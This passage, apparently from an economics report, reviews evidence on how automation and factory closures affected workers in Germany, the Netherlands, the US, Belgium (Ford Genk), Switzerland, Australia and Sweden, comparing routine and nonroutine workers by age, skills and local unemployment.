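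Among workers aged 55 and over, those in abstract jobs lost as much as those in routine jobs, and a university degree gave no protection, so routine work doesn't explain these losses. Battisti and colleagues suggest that retraining is less worthwhile near retirement. If a course costs €10,000 and makes a worker €2,000 a year more productive, the employer needs five years to recover the cost. That is acceptable for a 45-year-old but not for a 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65. Older workers may also find the new skills harder to learn. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In the Netherlands, Bessen and colleagues also found larger losses among older workers.

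The results by type of task fit less well with the idea that automation mainly harms routine workers. The table gives Genz and Schnabel's estimates of the difference between workers at investing and non-investing establishments over five years. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

| Type of work in 2011 | Days with original employer | Days with other employers | Days unemployed | Days outside the labour force |
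|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | +23 | −4 | −3 | −16 |
| Routine cognitive | −18 | +15 | +1 | +2 |
| Nonroutine manual | −69* | +50* | +9 | +9 |
| Nonroutine cognitive | −53* | +39* | +4* | +10* |

Machine operators and others in routine manual jobs stayed at least as long with employers that invested as with those that didn't. Nonroutine workers left earlier, and work for new employers made up for most of the time lost at the old one. Engineers and others in nonroutine cognitive jobs spent about 14 more days without a recorded job over five years, which Genz and Schnabel consider too few to matter economically.

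The type of equipment explains part of this result. The investing establishments bought mainly office and communication technology, in which the share of 4.0 equipment rose from zero to 13 per cent. Industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools counted in the survey as an older class, 3.0. A plant full of robots could therefore count as non-investing, and its operators could be in the comparison group for operators at investing plants. Genz and Schnabel suggest that earlier machines had affected routine manual workers before 2011. If so, the operators still employed in 2011 were those whose work the machines had not replaced.

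The results for factories alone are similar but weaker. In the production sector, workers at investing establishments spent 10 fewer days with their original employer, a difference that could be due to chance. Nonroutine cognitive workers, such as engineers and managers, were the only task group with a clear reduction. They spent 58 fewer days with their original employer but 53 more with others. A worker who changes employers with hardly a day of unemployment is in a very different position from an assembler who searches for a year. Some of the engineers and managers may have left because their experience with new technology attracted better offers, but the data don't show whether this happened.

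Women in routine manual jobs at investing establishments spent 87 fewer days with their original employer and 19 more days unemployed than comparable women elsewhere, while men in such jobs spent 39 more days with their original employer. The average for routine manual workers mostly reflects the men, since almost a third of the men in the sample did this kind of work but only 8 per cent of the women. The figures for women need some caution, because four types of task, two sexes and four outcomes give 32 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Even so, the women's results are a reason not to treat the average as proof that every group of routine workers was safe.

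The Dutch study provides only indirect evidence on how losses differ by task. Bessen and colleagues found larger losses among workers with a middle level of education, many of whom probably did routine work. But education is a poor measure of the tasks workers do, because a maintenance technician and a machine operator may have the same vocational diploma.

### What kind of technology, and what firms use it for

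Studies that put all new technology into one category can hide opposite effects. Bessen and colleagues found losses after firms automated but none after they invested in computers. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, made a similar distinction for the United States by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of work tasks. They selected breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They classed an invention as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembled the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning it should make workers more productive, if it resembled the nonroutine tasks.

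The same invention can be labour-augmenting for one occupation and labour-saving for another. A method of copying DNA, for example, counts as labour-augmenting for biochemists, who can use it in their research, but as labour-saving for laboratory technicians, because it resembles their routine procedures.

Kogan and colleagues followed the earnings of American workers using records from 1981 to 2016. Within each year, they compared workers whose combinations of occupation and industry were more or less exposed to new inventions. They measured exposure using patents granted to firms in a worker's industry, which doesn't show whether the worker's own employer used the invention. The results cover workers whose jobs new technology could affect, whether or not their own factory automated.

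The results for groups of workers fit the task model. Raising a group's exposure to labour-saving inventions from the median to the 90th percentile lowered its total pay by 4.6 per cent over ten years, mostly because employment fell. The same increase in exposure to labour-augmenting inventions raised total pay by 9.1 per cent, almost entirely because employment rose.

Individual workers exposed to labour-saving inventions lost considerably more than the changes in average pay suggest. In a hypothetical example, three people earn 20, 30 and 40, an average of 30. After a new machine arrives, the lowest-paid worker loses the job and the other two take 10 per cent pay cuts, leaving them with 27 and 36. Average pay among those still employed has risen to 31.5, although all three people are worse off.

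Labour-saving inventions reduced earnings in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs, and among workers with and without degrees. More than half of the average loss came from a higher risk of what Kogan and colleagues call job destruction, in which a worker changes employer and earns much less afterwards. This resembles the Dutch finding that the harm came from losing the job, but differs from the German finding that people who left generally found other work with little delay.

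Age made little difference to the effect of labour-saving inventions in the United States. This may not contradict the German and Dutch results, because Kogan and colleagues included only workers who were under 55 when the measurement began. Battisti and colleagues found their clear employment losses among workers aged 55 and over, so the American sample leaves out the group in which a similar pattern would be easiest to see.

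Among workers whose jobs labour-augmenting inventions should have improved, new entrants earned more but incumbents earned somewhat less, especially those who were older, highly paid or in white-collar jobs. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to incumbents having built their skills on an earlier generation of technology. A draughtsman with 20 years at the drawing board, for example, gains little from design software that a graduate already knows how to use.

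In an earlier version of the research, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) estimated these losses using a single measure that combined both kinds of invention. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation lowered the average worker's earnings by about 2 per cent over the following five years. Those who earned the most in their occupation and industry lost more than 4 per cent. A well-paid specialist can therefore lose more from new technology than a routine worker on modest pay.

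A machine's effect on jobs also depends on what the firm uses it to make. Suppose a workshop with ten machinists buys a computer-controlled lathe. If the workshop keeps making the same 1,000 parts a week, it may need only six machinists. If it uses the lathe to make a shape that the old machines could not cut, it may win a new customer, keep all ten machinists and hire two more. Economists call the first use process innovation and the second product innovation.

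Finnish manufacturers mostly used advanced machinery to make new types of product, according to Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022). The study compared firms that received public subsidies for the machinery with firms that applied unsuccessfully. Employment rose at the subsidised firms, and the mix of skills hardly changed. The comparison is persuasive because both groups wanted the machines. But the subsidies may have gone mainly to firms that planned to expand, so the result may not apply to a manufacturer that buys robots to cut its wage bill.

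Existing workers are not always safe in a growing firm. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster in employment and revenue than firms that didn't, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. For example, a firm's workforce might grow by 5 per cent a year before it automates and by 2 per cent a year afterwards, while its competitors' workforces grow by 1 per cent. The firm would still look like a successful employer in national statistics, but it would have fewer openings for workers whose tasks the machines had taken over. The faster overall growth may also have come before automation, since growing firms, like growing industries, can more easily afford to automate.

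These German, Dutch and American records all end in 2016 or earlier. They cover robots, computer-controlled machines and early smart-factory systems, but not the AI systems that factories and their engineering offices can buy now.

### Job protection, unions and works councils

German employers cannot easily replace one group of workers with another. Genz and Schnabel list several obstacles, including dismissal law, collective agreements and works councils, which employees elect to represent them to management. When dismissal is expensive, employers have more reason to retrain an operator or wait for the operator to retire. Genz and Schnabel expect larger effects in countries with weaker protection, such as the United States. They lacked data on which establishments had works councils or collective agreements, so they could not test the explanation.

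Battisti and colleagues found that routine workers moved into abstract jobs after organisational change only at firms that recognised a union, and that the extra moves were within the firm. German unions have no direct control over hiring or layoffs, but they advise firms on training and run their own courses. However, routine workers at firms with a union were no more likely to be in work three years later than those at firms without one. Unions therefore seem to have influenced which jobs people moved into more than whether they had work.

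Union recognition may also reflect other differences between firms. Battisti and colleagues counted a firm as recognising a union if it belonged to an employers' association. Such firms employed about 85 per cent of the workers in the sample. The remaining firms may have been smaller, less profitable or in industries with fewer skilled jobs. The researchers accounted for many such differences but could not cover them all.

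National institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Dutch employers also face legal limits on dismissals, and larger Dutch firms have works councils, yet Dutch incumbents lost income when their firms automated. Their losses were larger in smaller firms. This may be because small firms have weaker employee representation, but they also have fewer other jobs to offer. A displaced press operator might move to quality control or the stores in a plant of 1,000 people, but may have no other job to move to in a workshop of 12.

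The studies also measured different kinds of technological change, which seems at least as important. Bessen and colleagues measured bursts of spending on automation in the Netherlands, while in Germany Battisti and colleagues counted organisational changes and Genz and Schnabel mostly observed new office systems. The two countries might look more alike if researchers had used the same measure in both, but nobody has done so.

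### Layoffs and closures

Studies of incumbents can miss the workers who are worst off. Like Arntz and colleagues, Genz and Schnabel could not include plants that had closed before the 2016 survey. Workers at a plant that fails to modernise may also lose their jobs because a competitor has modernised. Comparing the two kinds of plant would then make modernisation look better for workers than it is.

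Routine workers may face more risk from a competitor's reorganisation than from their own employer's. Battisti and colleagues found that in industries where firms made one more organisational change on average, the routine share of employment fell by an additional 0.9 percentage points over three years, about four times the effect within a single firm. Roughly a quarter of this decline came from firms with many routine jobs closing and firms with fewer opening.

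Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani (2025), in *Restructuring and layoffs in the Industry 4.0 era*, examined 728 cases of large job cuts between 2013 and 2020 in a sample of 1,888 manufacturers from 19 European countries. The cases came from a Eurofound database of announcements in newspapers and company reports, which includes events that affect at least 100 jobs, or at least 10 per cent of the workforce at a site with more than 250 employees. The technologies they studied were advanced robots, 3D printing and machines connected through sensors and networks.

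Firms with greater exposure to these technologies were less likely to restructure. When they did restructure, they were less likely to close a plant and more likely to cut part of the workforce, and they laid off fewer people. Exposure was not clearly linked to new hiring, and it did not make firms significantly more likely to move production abroad instead of closing. Lamperti and colleagues suggest that the technologies make firms more productive and better able to withstand a fall in demand. Owners who have spent heavily on specialised machines and training also lose much of that money if they close the plant.

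The evidence that the technology itself prevented closures is weak. Lamperti and colleagues did not observe which firms had bought it. They estimated each firm's exposure from its industry's imports of such equipment and the value of the firm's buildings and machinery per employee. A steel mill with expensive furnaces and no robots could count as highly exposed if other steelmakers were importing robots. Firms with valuable equipment also have other reasons to stay open. They accounted for productivity, debt, size and several other differences between firms, but a firm with good prospects is more likely both to invest and to survive.

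The database does not consistently record which kinds of workers lost their jobs, so a smaller layoff may still have consisted entirely of assemblers. When a plant closes, the engineers lose their jobs too, but in a partial cut after automation, management can keep them and dismiss the operators. Those operators then look for work in a region where other employers may be buying the same machines.

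Closures and mass layoffs do more concentrated damage than automation. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues compared their results with research on mass layoffs and concluded that automation displaces far fewer workers, and more gradually. A firm that automates over several years may let go of a few people at a time, so they don't have to compete with hundreds of former colleagues for the same jobs.

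## Who found work after the Ford plant in Genk closed?

When Ford closed its car factory in Genk, in the Belgian province of Limburg, thousands of people in one area lost their jobs within a few months. In *Routine-biased technical change*, Goos, Rademakers and Röttger (2021) used a survey of these workers to find out who had a job a year and a half later. Their study is the most direct test of whether digital skills help displaced factory workers, because it covers both digital skills and the ability to do nonroutine tasks, and everyone surveyed had worked at the same plant.

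### Why Ford closed the plant

Ford announced the closure in October 2012. The news was a surprise because a 2010 agreement had cut staff costs by 12 per cent and promised job security until 2020. Ford's managers said the company had about 20 per cent too much production capacity in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2015)336* (2015), a proposal to help fund support for the workers. Ford moved the plant's three models, the Mondeo, S-Max and Galaxy, to Valencia in Spain. The factory shut on 18 December 2014 (The Brussels Times, 2024).

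The Commission says construction companies, small and medium-sized firms, healthcare organisations and public institutions were among those interested in hiring former Ford workers. Infrabel, which runs the Belgian rail network, was also recruiting. The employers looking for staff were not mainly automated factories, and new machines had not caused the job losses in Genk. At least one local car industry supplier, Punch Powertrain, was growing so fast that it could not find enough people, a union leader told Just Auto, a trade news site. But he did not say how many of its recruits came from Ford or what they did there.

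The study therefore shows which workers were in demand in the wider labour market. This makes it a reasonable test of routine-biased technical change, a hypothesis about labour demand across the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about whom a factory hires after installing robots.

### Who had a job after a year and a half

Of the 528 people surveyed, 24 per cent had a job, 20 per cent were unemployed and 56 per cent had taken early retirement. These figures come from *Employment and well-being after plant closure* (Oesch, Köster and colleagues, 2023), which compares the Genk closure with others in Europe. Employment was low mainly because Ford offered early retirement to everyone aged 52 or over, and almost all accepted.

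Among workers too young for the scheme, about 60 per cent had a job and about 40 per cent were unemployed or outside the labour force. These figures are a better guide to how hard it was to find work than the 24 per cent, which is a share of all respondents, including retirees.

Goos, Rademakers and Röttger found that workers with nonroutine competencies were substantially more likely to be back in work, as were workers with digital skills. Both results fit the hypothesis of routine-biased technical change. But a displaced assembler deciding what to learn would need to know whether employers valued basic computer use, programming or something in between.

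Those who found work were doing more nonroutine tasks than before, for lower wages and on less permanent contracts. The change in tasks may not be due to technology. Car assembly is unusually routine, so someone who leaves it for almost any other job will probably do more varied work, whether or not employers are buying computers. The lower wages show that moving into nonroutine work does not always raise a worker's pay. A worker who leaves a car plant after 20 years may lose seniority pay and knowledge that is useful only in that plant, and a new employer has no reason to pay for either.

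These results all come from a small sample. About 230 respondents had not retired, and only about 125 had a new job. If researchers split the 230 into equal groups with and without digital skills, the groups' employment rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A survey of this size can detect a large advantage, but any estimate of how large will be imprecise.

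### Who answered the survey

Ford notified the Belgian authorities of 4,295 dismissals, according to FPS Employment's *L'impact de FORD Genk et ses sous-traitants*, a ministry analysis of the job losses. About one in eight of these workers answered the survey, and they may not be typical of the rest.

The survey probably over-represents retired people. Of the 4,500 workers whom the Commission expected to use the support programme, 28 per cent were 55 or older, while the share of early retirees in the survey was twice as high. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the programme also covered suppliers' staff, some retired workers may not have wanted its help, and Ford's early-retirement scheme started at 52. Still, the difference is large, and retired people have more time to fill in questionnaires. If they are over-represented, the 24 per cent employment rate understates the rate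 for the whole workforce, but the rate among younger workers is unaffected.

The survey may also have missed some unemployed people. Eighteen months after the closure, the union leader told Just Auto that about 1,500 of 5,500 workers, or 27 per cent, were still unemployed. *Agreement on Ford Genk site masterplan*, a report by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS, put the share still out of work after nearly two years at more than a third. That report covered about 6,000 people from Ford and its suppliers, and the union leader thought that suppliers' workers had more trouble because they had less skill and education. Such figures also depend on whether early retirees are counted as out of work, so they cannot be used to determine how accurate the survey is.

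A low response rate affects the comparison between skill groups only if the missing people differ from those who replied. In a survey of five Swiss factory closures, Oesch and colleagues found that machine operators were less likely to answer than managers and technicians. If the same happened in Genk, the true advantage of nonroutine workers was larger than the Genk survey suggests if the missing operators were mostly unemployed, and smaller if they were mostly busy in new jobs.

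Workers who left before the plant closed may also skew the comparison between technicians and assemblers. A Ford spokesman told Just Auto that the company gave its workers 26 months of work after the announcement, so anyone with a good offer had time to accept it. The Commission counted 3,701 Ford dismissals in the last four months of 2014, about 600 fewer than the total Ford had notified. Some of the 600 had lost their jobs in 2013, and others may have resigned. If technicians received more early offers than assemblers, a survey of people who stayed until the closure leaves out the technicians who found work most easily and understates how much better technicians did.

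### Were digital skills the reason?

The closure put the plant's workers out of a job, but it did not determine which of them had digital skills. Suppose a few assemblers had taught themselves to use the computers on the line. They may have done so because they were curious, quick to learn or keen on promotion. Other employers would value those qualities too, so these assemblers might have found work sooner than their colleagues even without computer skills.

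Researchers can account for age and schooling, which are easy to record in a survey, but less easily for curiosity or persistence. Getting a job can also be the cause of someone's digital skills. If someone learns to use stock-control software in a new warehouse job, a survey that asks about skills afterwards would make it look as if those skills had helped them get hired.

The Genk results are good evidence that workers with digital skills did better, but much weaker evidence that the skills were the reason. Sending employers applications that differ only in whether they list digital skills is a better way to test that.

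The retirement scheme also limits the result. Nearly everyone aged 52 or over left the labour market, so the survey contains little information on whether digital skills would help a 58-year-old assembler find work.

### What early retirement cost

Goos, Rademakers and Röttger call Ford's scheme "crude" because eligibility depended on age, not skills. They find that it significantly reduced employment among older workers with nonroutine competencies, many of whom could have found other jobs.

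The rule for who can retire early affects how many people find work. In an invented example, 40 of 100 workers aged 52 or over have nonroutine competencies and 60 do not. Without early retirement, half of the first group and a fifth of the second would find work, or 20 and 12 people. If all 100 retired early, 32 fewer people would find work, compared with 12 fewer if early retirement were limited to those without nonroutine competencies.

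Nobody can observe whether a retired technician would have found a job. An estimate based on younger technicians will be too optimistic if employers avoid hiring older people, and the Swiss closures suggest that they do. *Smooth transition or permanent exit?* (Oesch and Baumann, 2014), an earlier study of the same five plants, estimated how often men of different ages and occupations were still without work two years later. The estimate was 6 to 10 per cent for white-collar men under 55 and 23 per cent for those aged 55 to 59 with a middle level of education.

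Most of the unemployed aged 55 and over were looking for work rather than waiting for their pensions. Of this group, 46 per cent had applied for more than 100 jobs, and another 26 per cent for between 50 and 100.

Early retirement also has benefits that employment figures don't measure. When Oesch and colleagues followed up with the Swiss workers 11 years after the closures, those who had retired soon after losing their jobs were the most satisfied with their lives. The people with the most unstable careers had been 48 or 49 on average when their plant closed, though there were only 22 of them. Oesch and colleagues argue that workers in their late forties and early fifties are too young to retire but old enough that starting again is hard. At Genk, a 51-year-old assembler would have been in that position, while a colleague a year older could leave with a pension.

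### How much depended on local unemployment

Early retirement makes closures difficult to compare, because a generous scheme lowers both employment and unemployment among a plant's former workers. The last column of the table therefore leaves out people who had retired or were on other schemes for older workers. The other figures come from Oesch and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

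| Plant and year of closure | Local unemployment | Years after closure | Employed, all respondents | Employed, excluding retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan Hunter shipyard, Tyneside, 1993 | Above 11% | 2 | 44% | 44% |
| Ford, Genk, 2014 | 8% | 1.5 | 24% | 55% |
| Moulinex appliances, Normandy, 2001 | About 8% | 2 | 32% | 52% |
| Machine tools, Geneva, 2009–10 | 6.9% | 2 | 44% | 48% |
| MG Rover cars, Birmingham, 2005 | Below 6% | 3 | 89% | 89% |
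| Printing company, Biel, 2009–10 | 5.5% | 2 | 70% | 73% |
| Metal and plastic parts, Solothurn, 2009–10 | 4.6–5.0% | 2 | 82% | 83% |
| Chemicals, Solothurn, 2009 | 3.3% | 2 | 80% | 86% |
| Printing machines, Bern, 2009–10 | 2.5–2.9% | 2 | 61% | 85% |

Roughly half of the people who had not retired were back in work where local unemployment was about 7 per cent or more, compared with between 73 and 89 per cent where it was lower. Genk and Moulinex differ in the column for all respondents but are similar in the last column, at 55 and 52 per cent. Genk's 55 per cent is slightly below the 60 per cent for workers under 52, probably because it includes a few older people who had not retired and because of rounding.

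Nine closures are too few to separate the effect of local unemployment from that of their other differences. The Swiss plants are the fairest comparison because their workers had the same unemployment insurance and similar training systems. Yet, excluding retired people, the employment rate was 48 per cent in Geneva and at least 83 per cent in Bern and Solothurn. Oesch and colleagues note that Geneva's economy also relies more on services, while Solothurn has many industrial firms, so the number of suitable employers may have mattered as much as the unemployment rate.

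There was a similar contrast between two British shipyards. Swan Hunter's yard closed during a period of high unemployment, and two years later only 44 per cent of its workers had found jobs. When Harland and Wolff stopped building ships in Belfast in 2003, during a boom, 80 per cent of the workers who answered a survey were back in work within 18 months. In Finland, about 60 per cent of workers from Perlos, a supplier to the phone maker Nokia, had jobs a year after their plant closed in 2007, but a year and a half later, after the recession had arrived, a third were unemployed.

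The MG Rover figure should be read with caution. *Employment outcomes and plant closures in a post-industrial city*, by Bailey, Chapain and de Ruyter, puts the job losses from the closure at 6,300, but only 204 people answered the survey three years later, and hardly any of them had retired. Respondents had also had twice as long as the Genk workers to find work. *Plant closures, precariousness and policy responses*, a follow-up ten years after the closure, confirmed that the great majority had found new jobs but also reported significant problems. Atkins (2026), in *Skills matter in place-based green industrial policy*, credits skills support with softening the closure's effect on the region but also found unequal outcomes among workers.

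Workers fared much better after a more recent closure in Flanders, the Belgian region that includes Genk. The bus maker Van Hool went bankrupt in 2024, and 2,404 people lost their jobs. According to newmobility.news' *Three-quarters of former Van Hool employees are already back at work* (2026), 1,793 of them, or 75 per cent, were back at work two years later, and about one in ten was still looking. More than half had been over 45. The Flemish employment minister credited guidance and training, but a spokesman for the public employment service also pointed to the strong local labour market, which had 500 vacancies for technicians and maintenance mechanics when the company failed. Those vacancies would have helped Van Hool's technicians more directly than its assemblers.

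### Age and type of job

Workers at the same plant face the same local unemployment, so other factors must explain why some find jobs and others do not. In Switzerland, the largest differences were by age. Oesch and Baumann found that 87 per cent of workers in their forties had a job about two years after their plants closed, compared with 82 per cent of those aged 50 to 54 and 53 per cent of those aged 55 to 59. Among those aged 60 and over, many of whom had retired, the figure was 12 per cent.

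White-collar workers, such as managers, technicians and clerks, had an employment rate of 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for blue-collar workers. The gap was small partly because more white-collar workers had retired early. Among men under 55, the share still out of work was 6 to 10 per cent for white-collar workers, 14 to 18 per cent for blue-collar workers who had typically completed an apprenticeship, and 20 to 25 per cent for blue-collar workers with little schooling.

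The white-collar and blue-collar categories correspond only loosely to nonroutine and routine work, since payroll clerks do routine white-collar work and maintenance fitters do nonroutine blue-collar work. The Swiss results are compatible with the Genk finding that nonroutine workers did better, but do not confirm it. They also suggest that for workers aged 55 or over, age matters at least as much as the kind of work they did.

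Factory experience remained useful in Switzerland, where about two thirds of those who found work returned to manufacturing or construction, although manufacturing provided less than a quarter of Swiss jobs. Oesch and Baumann did not record how automated the new workplaces were. Of the new contracts, 86 per cent were permanent, and hourly pay for full-time workers was only 2.5 per cent lower on average. Losses again fell mainly on older people. Pay rose by 8 or 9 per cent for workers under 30 but fell by 12 per cent for those aged 55 to 59 who found a job.

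### The end of car making in Australia

None of these surveys compares displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. *Impacts on Workers from the Shutdown of a National Automotive Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, Johnston and de New) makes that comparison for Australia, where Ford, General Motors and Toyota closed their last car plants in 2016 and 2017. About 14,000 people lost their jobs at the car makers and their suppliers. The reasons for the closures included an overvalued currency, high costs, smaller subsidies and a shift in demand towards small foreign cars, so automation was not the main cause here either.

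Abayasekara and colleagues used tax and welfare records to follow more than 4,000 blue-collar car workers and compared them with workers in the same occupations in construction and other manufacturing. They identified the car workers from the 2011 census, before the companies announced the closures, so someone who left for a better job in 2015 remains in the study. This largely avoids the problem of early leavers, but it may also make the estimated losses smaller, since some workers had moved on before the plants closed.

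In the year after the closures, employment among the car workers was 6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Income from wages and salaries fell by 29 per cent, far more than employment, so much of the loss must have come from lower pay or less work among people who had jobs. The share who changed occupation rose by 15 percentage points. Most of these effects lasted for the next five years.

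Support was unusually generous. Workers had about three years' notice, and those on the production line received redundancy payments of between 80,000 and 96,500 Australian dollars. The payments may have let some people search longer or choose to stop working, in which case the employment losses would make their job prospects look worse than they were.

Older workers in lower-skilled jobs lost the most, with employment falling by 12 percentage points and salary income by 44 per cent. Younger workers in higher-skilled jobs were the least affected. The higher-skilled workers were technicians and tradespeople, and the lower-skilled workers were machine operators, drivers and labourers. Many of the operators did routine work, but drivers and labourers often do nonroutine manual work, so the Australian results combine the effects of doing routine tasks and having few formal skills. Studies that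 use national registers to classify displaced workers by task come closer to separating these effects.

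## Do displaced routine workers lose more than other displaced workers?

In Germany and Sweden, routine workers lost considerably more than other workers when their employers closed or laid off much of their staff. In both countries, this routine penalty came mainly from time without work. Two studies measured it with national registers, which hold employment and earnings records for almost the whole workforce. Researchers can use the registers to follow everyone from a closed plant for years, whereas the Genk survey covered only the workers who chose to answer.

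### Mass layoffs in Germany

*Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss* (Blien, Dauth and Roth, 2019) followed 312,634 workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at 9,230 German workplaces between 1980 and 2010. Each workplace had at least 50 employees and lost at least 30 per cent of them within a year, after two years of fairly stable employment. The workers were aged 25 to 50 and had worked full time for the previous three years. The records cover their earnings and days in work for three years before the layoff and up to six years after it.

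Blien and colleagues measured routine intensity using surveys of German employees from 1985, 1991 and 1999. In every survey, employees answered questions about whether their employer prescribed the content of their job in minute detail and whether the same sequence of work repeated regularly. An occupation's routine intensity is the share of its workers who answered "almost always" to both. In 1985 this share was 32 per cent among assemblers, 8 per cent among mechanics and under 1 per cent among engineers. It was 28 per cent among cleaners and only 5 per cent among office workers, although the task model treats cleaning as nonroutine and much office work as routine. The German measure therefore mainly identifies closely prescribed, repetitive work, much of it in factories.

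The researchers then ran an event study, which lines workers up by time since layoff instead of by calendar date. They measured each worker's earnings as a percentage of that worker's average before the layoff, counting quarters without work as zero. They then estimated how much further earnings fell for each extra point of routine intensity. Because assemblers differ from engineers in many ways besides routine intensity, the researchers compared workers only within five broad occupational groups, such as assemblers with mechanics.

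This design compares displaced workers with each other, so it has no comparison group of workers who kept their jobs to show what would have happened without the layoff. Before the layoffs, earnings had grown slightly more slowly in more routine occupations. Blien and colleagues extended that trend in a straight line and subtracted it from the earnings gap after the layoffs. If routine workers had been falling behind by half a point a year, for example, 1 point of any gap two years later would have appeared even without the layoff. The actual correction was small.

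In the first quarter after a layoff, the average worker earned 29 per cent less than in the last quarter before it. The table shows the additional loss for a worker whose occupation was 5 points more routine, a typical difference between similar occupations. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points of the worker's earlier level.

| Additional loss from 5 points more routine intensity | First quarter after layoff | Average over six years | Total over six years |
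|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 3.08 | 1.91 | €4,628 |
| Days in work | 3.10 | 1.65 | 36 days |
| Daily wage | 0.39 | 0.49 | |

Earnings are days worked multiplied by the daily wage, so the table can be used to compare the effects of lost days and lower wages. In the first quarter, lost days reduced earnings about eight times as much as lower wages did, and Blien and colleagues attribute almost 90 per cent of the additional earnings loss to time without work. Over six years, the 36 lost days at the average daily wage of €110 come to almost €4,000, most of the €4,628 loss. Lower wages mattered more as people returned to work, and eventually accounted for about a third of the remaining loss.

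Five points is a small difference in routine intensity, given that assemblers and mechanics were 24 points apart in 1985. If the penalty rises linearly with routine intensity, as the calculation assumes, an assembler with average earnings would lose about 15 percentage points more of their earnings than a mechanic in the first quarter, and about €22,000 more over six years. In the raw figures, first-quarter earnings fell by 46 per cent among workers from the most routine fourth of the distribution and by 21 per cent among those from the least routine fourth.

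The immediate penalty is more certain than the six-year total. Blien and colleagues' main calculation compares workers with their own past. When they instead adjusted for recorded characteristics of workers and their employers, the first-quarter penalty hardly changed, but the total for a 5-point difference fell by half, to about €2,200. The results depended less on how they measured routine work. When they used a measure based on the share of routine tasks in each job, a typical difference between similar occupations again deepened the first-quarter loss by about 3 points.

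The penalty was about the same for workers in their twenties, thirties and forties. It was also similar in manufacturing and other industries, although the estimate for the latter is less precise. The six-year average penalty rose from 0.31 percentage points of earnings for each point of routine intensity in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2000s. This increase is consistent with a continuing fall in demand for routine work, but it could also reflect changes in the kinds of workplace that cut jobs.

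German studies differ on whether routine workers take longer to find new work. Bachmann, Cim and Green found that routine workers were more likely to become unemployed but did not stay unemployed for longer. Blien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their study covers only mass layoffs, in which job loss depends less on a worker's own performance.

### Closures and mass layoffs in Sweden

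*Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (Yakymovych, 2022) covers 84,896 Swedes whose workplaces closed or lost at least 80 per cent of their staff between 1997 and 2014. The sample is broader than the German one, with workplaces as small as five employees and workers as old as 62. It also includes people who left in the months before a closure and the few who kept their jobs after a mass layoff, so management's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect the results.

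Yakymovych calculated the share of routine tasks in each of 96 occupations, using the same American occupational ratings as Autor and colleagues, and classed the 15 with the highest shares as routine. About a quarter of the displaced workers had held routine jobs. Of these, 81 per cent were machine operators or assemblers and 91 per cent worked in manufacturing. The Swedish results therefore largely compare factory operators with other displaced workers.

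Yakymovych matched each displaced worker with a similar worker who was not displaced, and estimated the losses of routine and nonroutine workers separately. The German study had no such comparison group.

| Loss compared with stayers | Nonroutine workers | Routine workers | Routine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, first year after closure | 20% | 39% | 19 points |
| Earnings, total from the year of closure to the eighth year after | 1.26 years' pay | 2.22 years' pay | 0.96 years' pay |
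| Monthly wage of those in work, first year | About 2% | About 7% | About 5 points |
| Extra days unemployed, first year | 39 | 88 | 49 |
| Extra days unemployed, total by the sixth year | 126 | 307 | 181 |

In the first year, routine workers were also 11 percentage points more likely than nonroutine workers to be out of work. Yakymovych counted people as in work if they earned at least three months' pay at a low blue-collar wage during the year, so someone who found a job in November would probably count as out of work. The count of unemployed days does not depend on this threshold, and it suggests that most of the routine workers had not chosen to stop working, because Swedes have to register as unemployed to receive benefits.

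The wage penalty is less certain than the employment penalty. Wage records were missing for about half of private-sector workers. When Yakymovych counted the most routine half of workers as routine, instead of the most routine quarter, the wage penalty was clear only in the first year.

The earnings penalty shrank from 19 points in the first year to about 5 in the tenth, but this does not mean that routine workers caught up with nonroutine workers. The calculation compares displaced workers in each group with those who kept their jobs. Among those who kept their jobs, real earnings rose over the decade by only about 6 per cent for routine workers, compared with 20 per cent for nonroutine workers. By the tenth year, displaced nonroutine workers were further above their old earnings than routine workers who had kept their jobs.

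Yakymovych found no sign that displaced white-collar workers lost more if their jobs had been routine, but this result is based on few people, since only about 1,200 of the displaced routine workers were clerks. Among blue-collar workers, the penalty for having held a routine job was about as large as in the whole sample. In services, the penalty disappeared after about two years.

The Swedish penalty looks far larger than the German figure of 3 points, mainly because the German figure is for a 5-point difference in routine intensity, while the Swedish one is for the gap between the most routine 25% of workers and everyone else. Comparing the most and least routine 25% in both countries gives similar results. Their raw earnings losses differed by 24 points in Germany in the first quarter after the layoff and by 22 points in Sweden in the first year.

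### Does moving to nonroutine work reduce the loss?

Displaced operators might do better by leaving routine work if demand for it is falling, and many did leave. In Germany, displaced workers from more routine occupations later spent less time in the same broad occupational group and more time in others. Among displaced workers in Sweden who were in work five years later and whose occupation Yakymovych could observe, 79 per cent of routine workers had changed occupation, compared with 60 per cent of nonroutine workers. Of the routine workers who changed, 70 per cent had moved to nonroutine work.

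The next table gives these Swedish workers' average earnings over the five years after the closure, as a percentage of their average over the four years before it.

| Occupation in the fifth year | Formerly routine workers | Formerly nonroutine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same occupation as before | 107% | 114% |
| Different routine occupation | 101% | 106% |
| Different nonroutine occupation | 90% | 112% |

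Routine workers who moved to nonroutine jobs had the lowest earnings of any group. Their earnings appeared to move closer to those of routine workers who had stayed in their occupation, but only near the end of the ten years and by a small amount at most.

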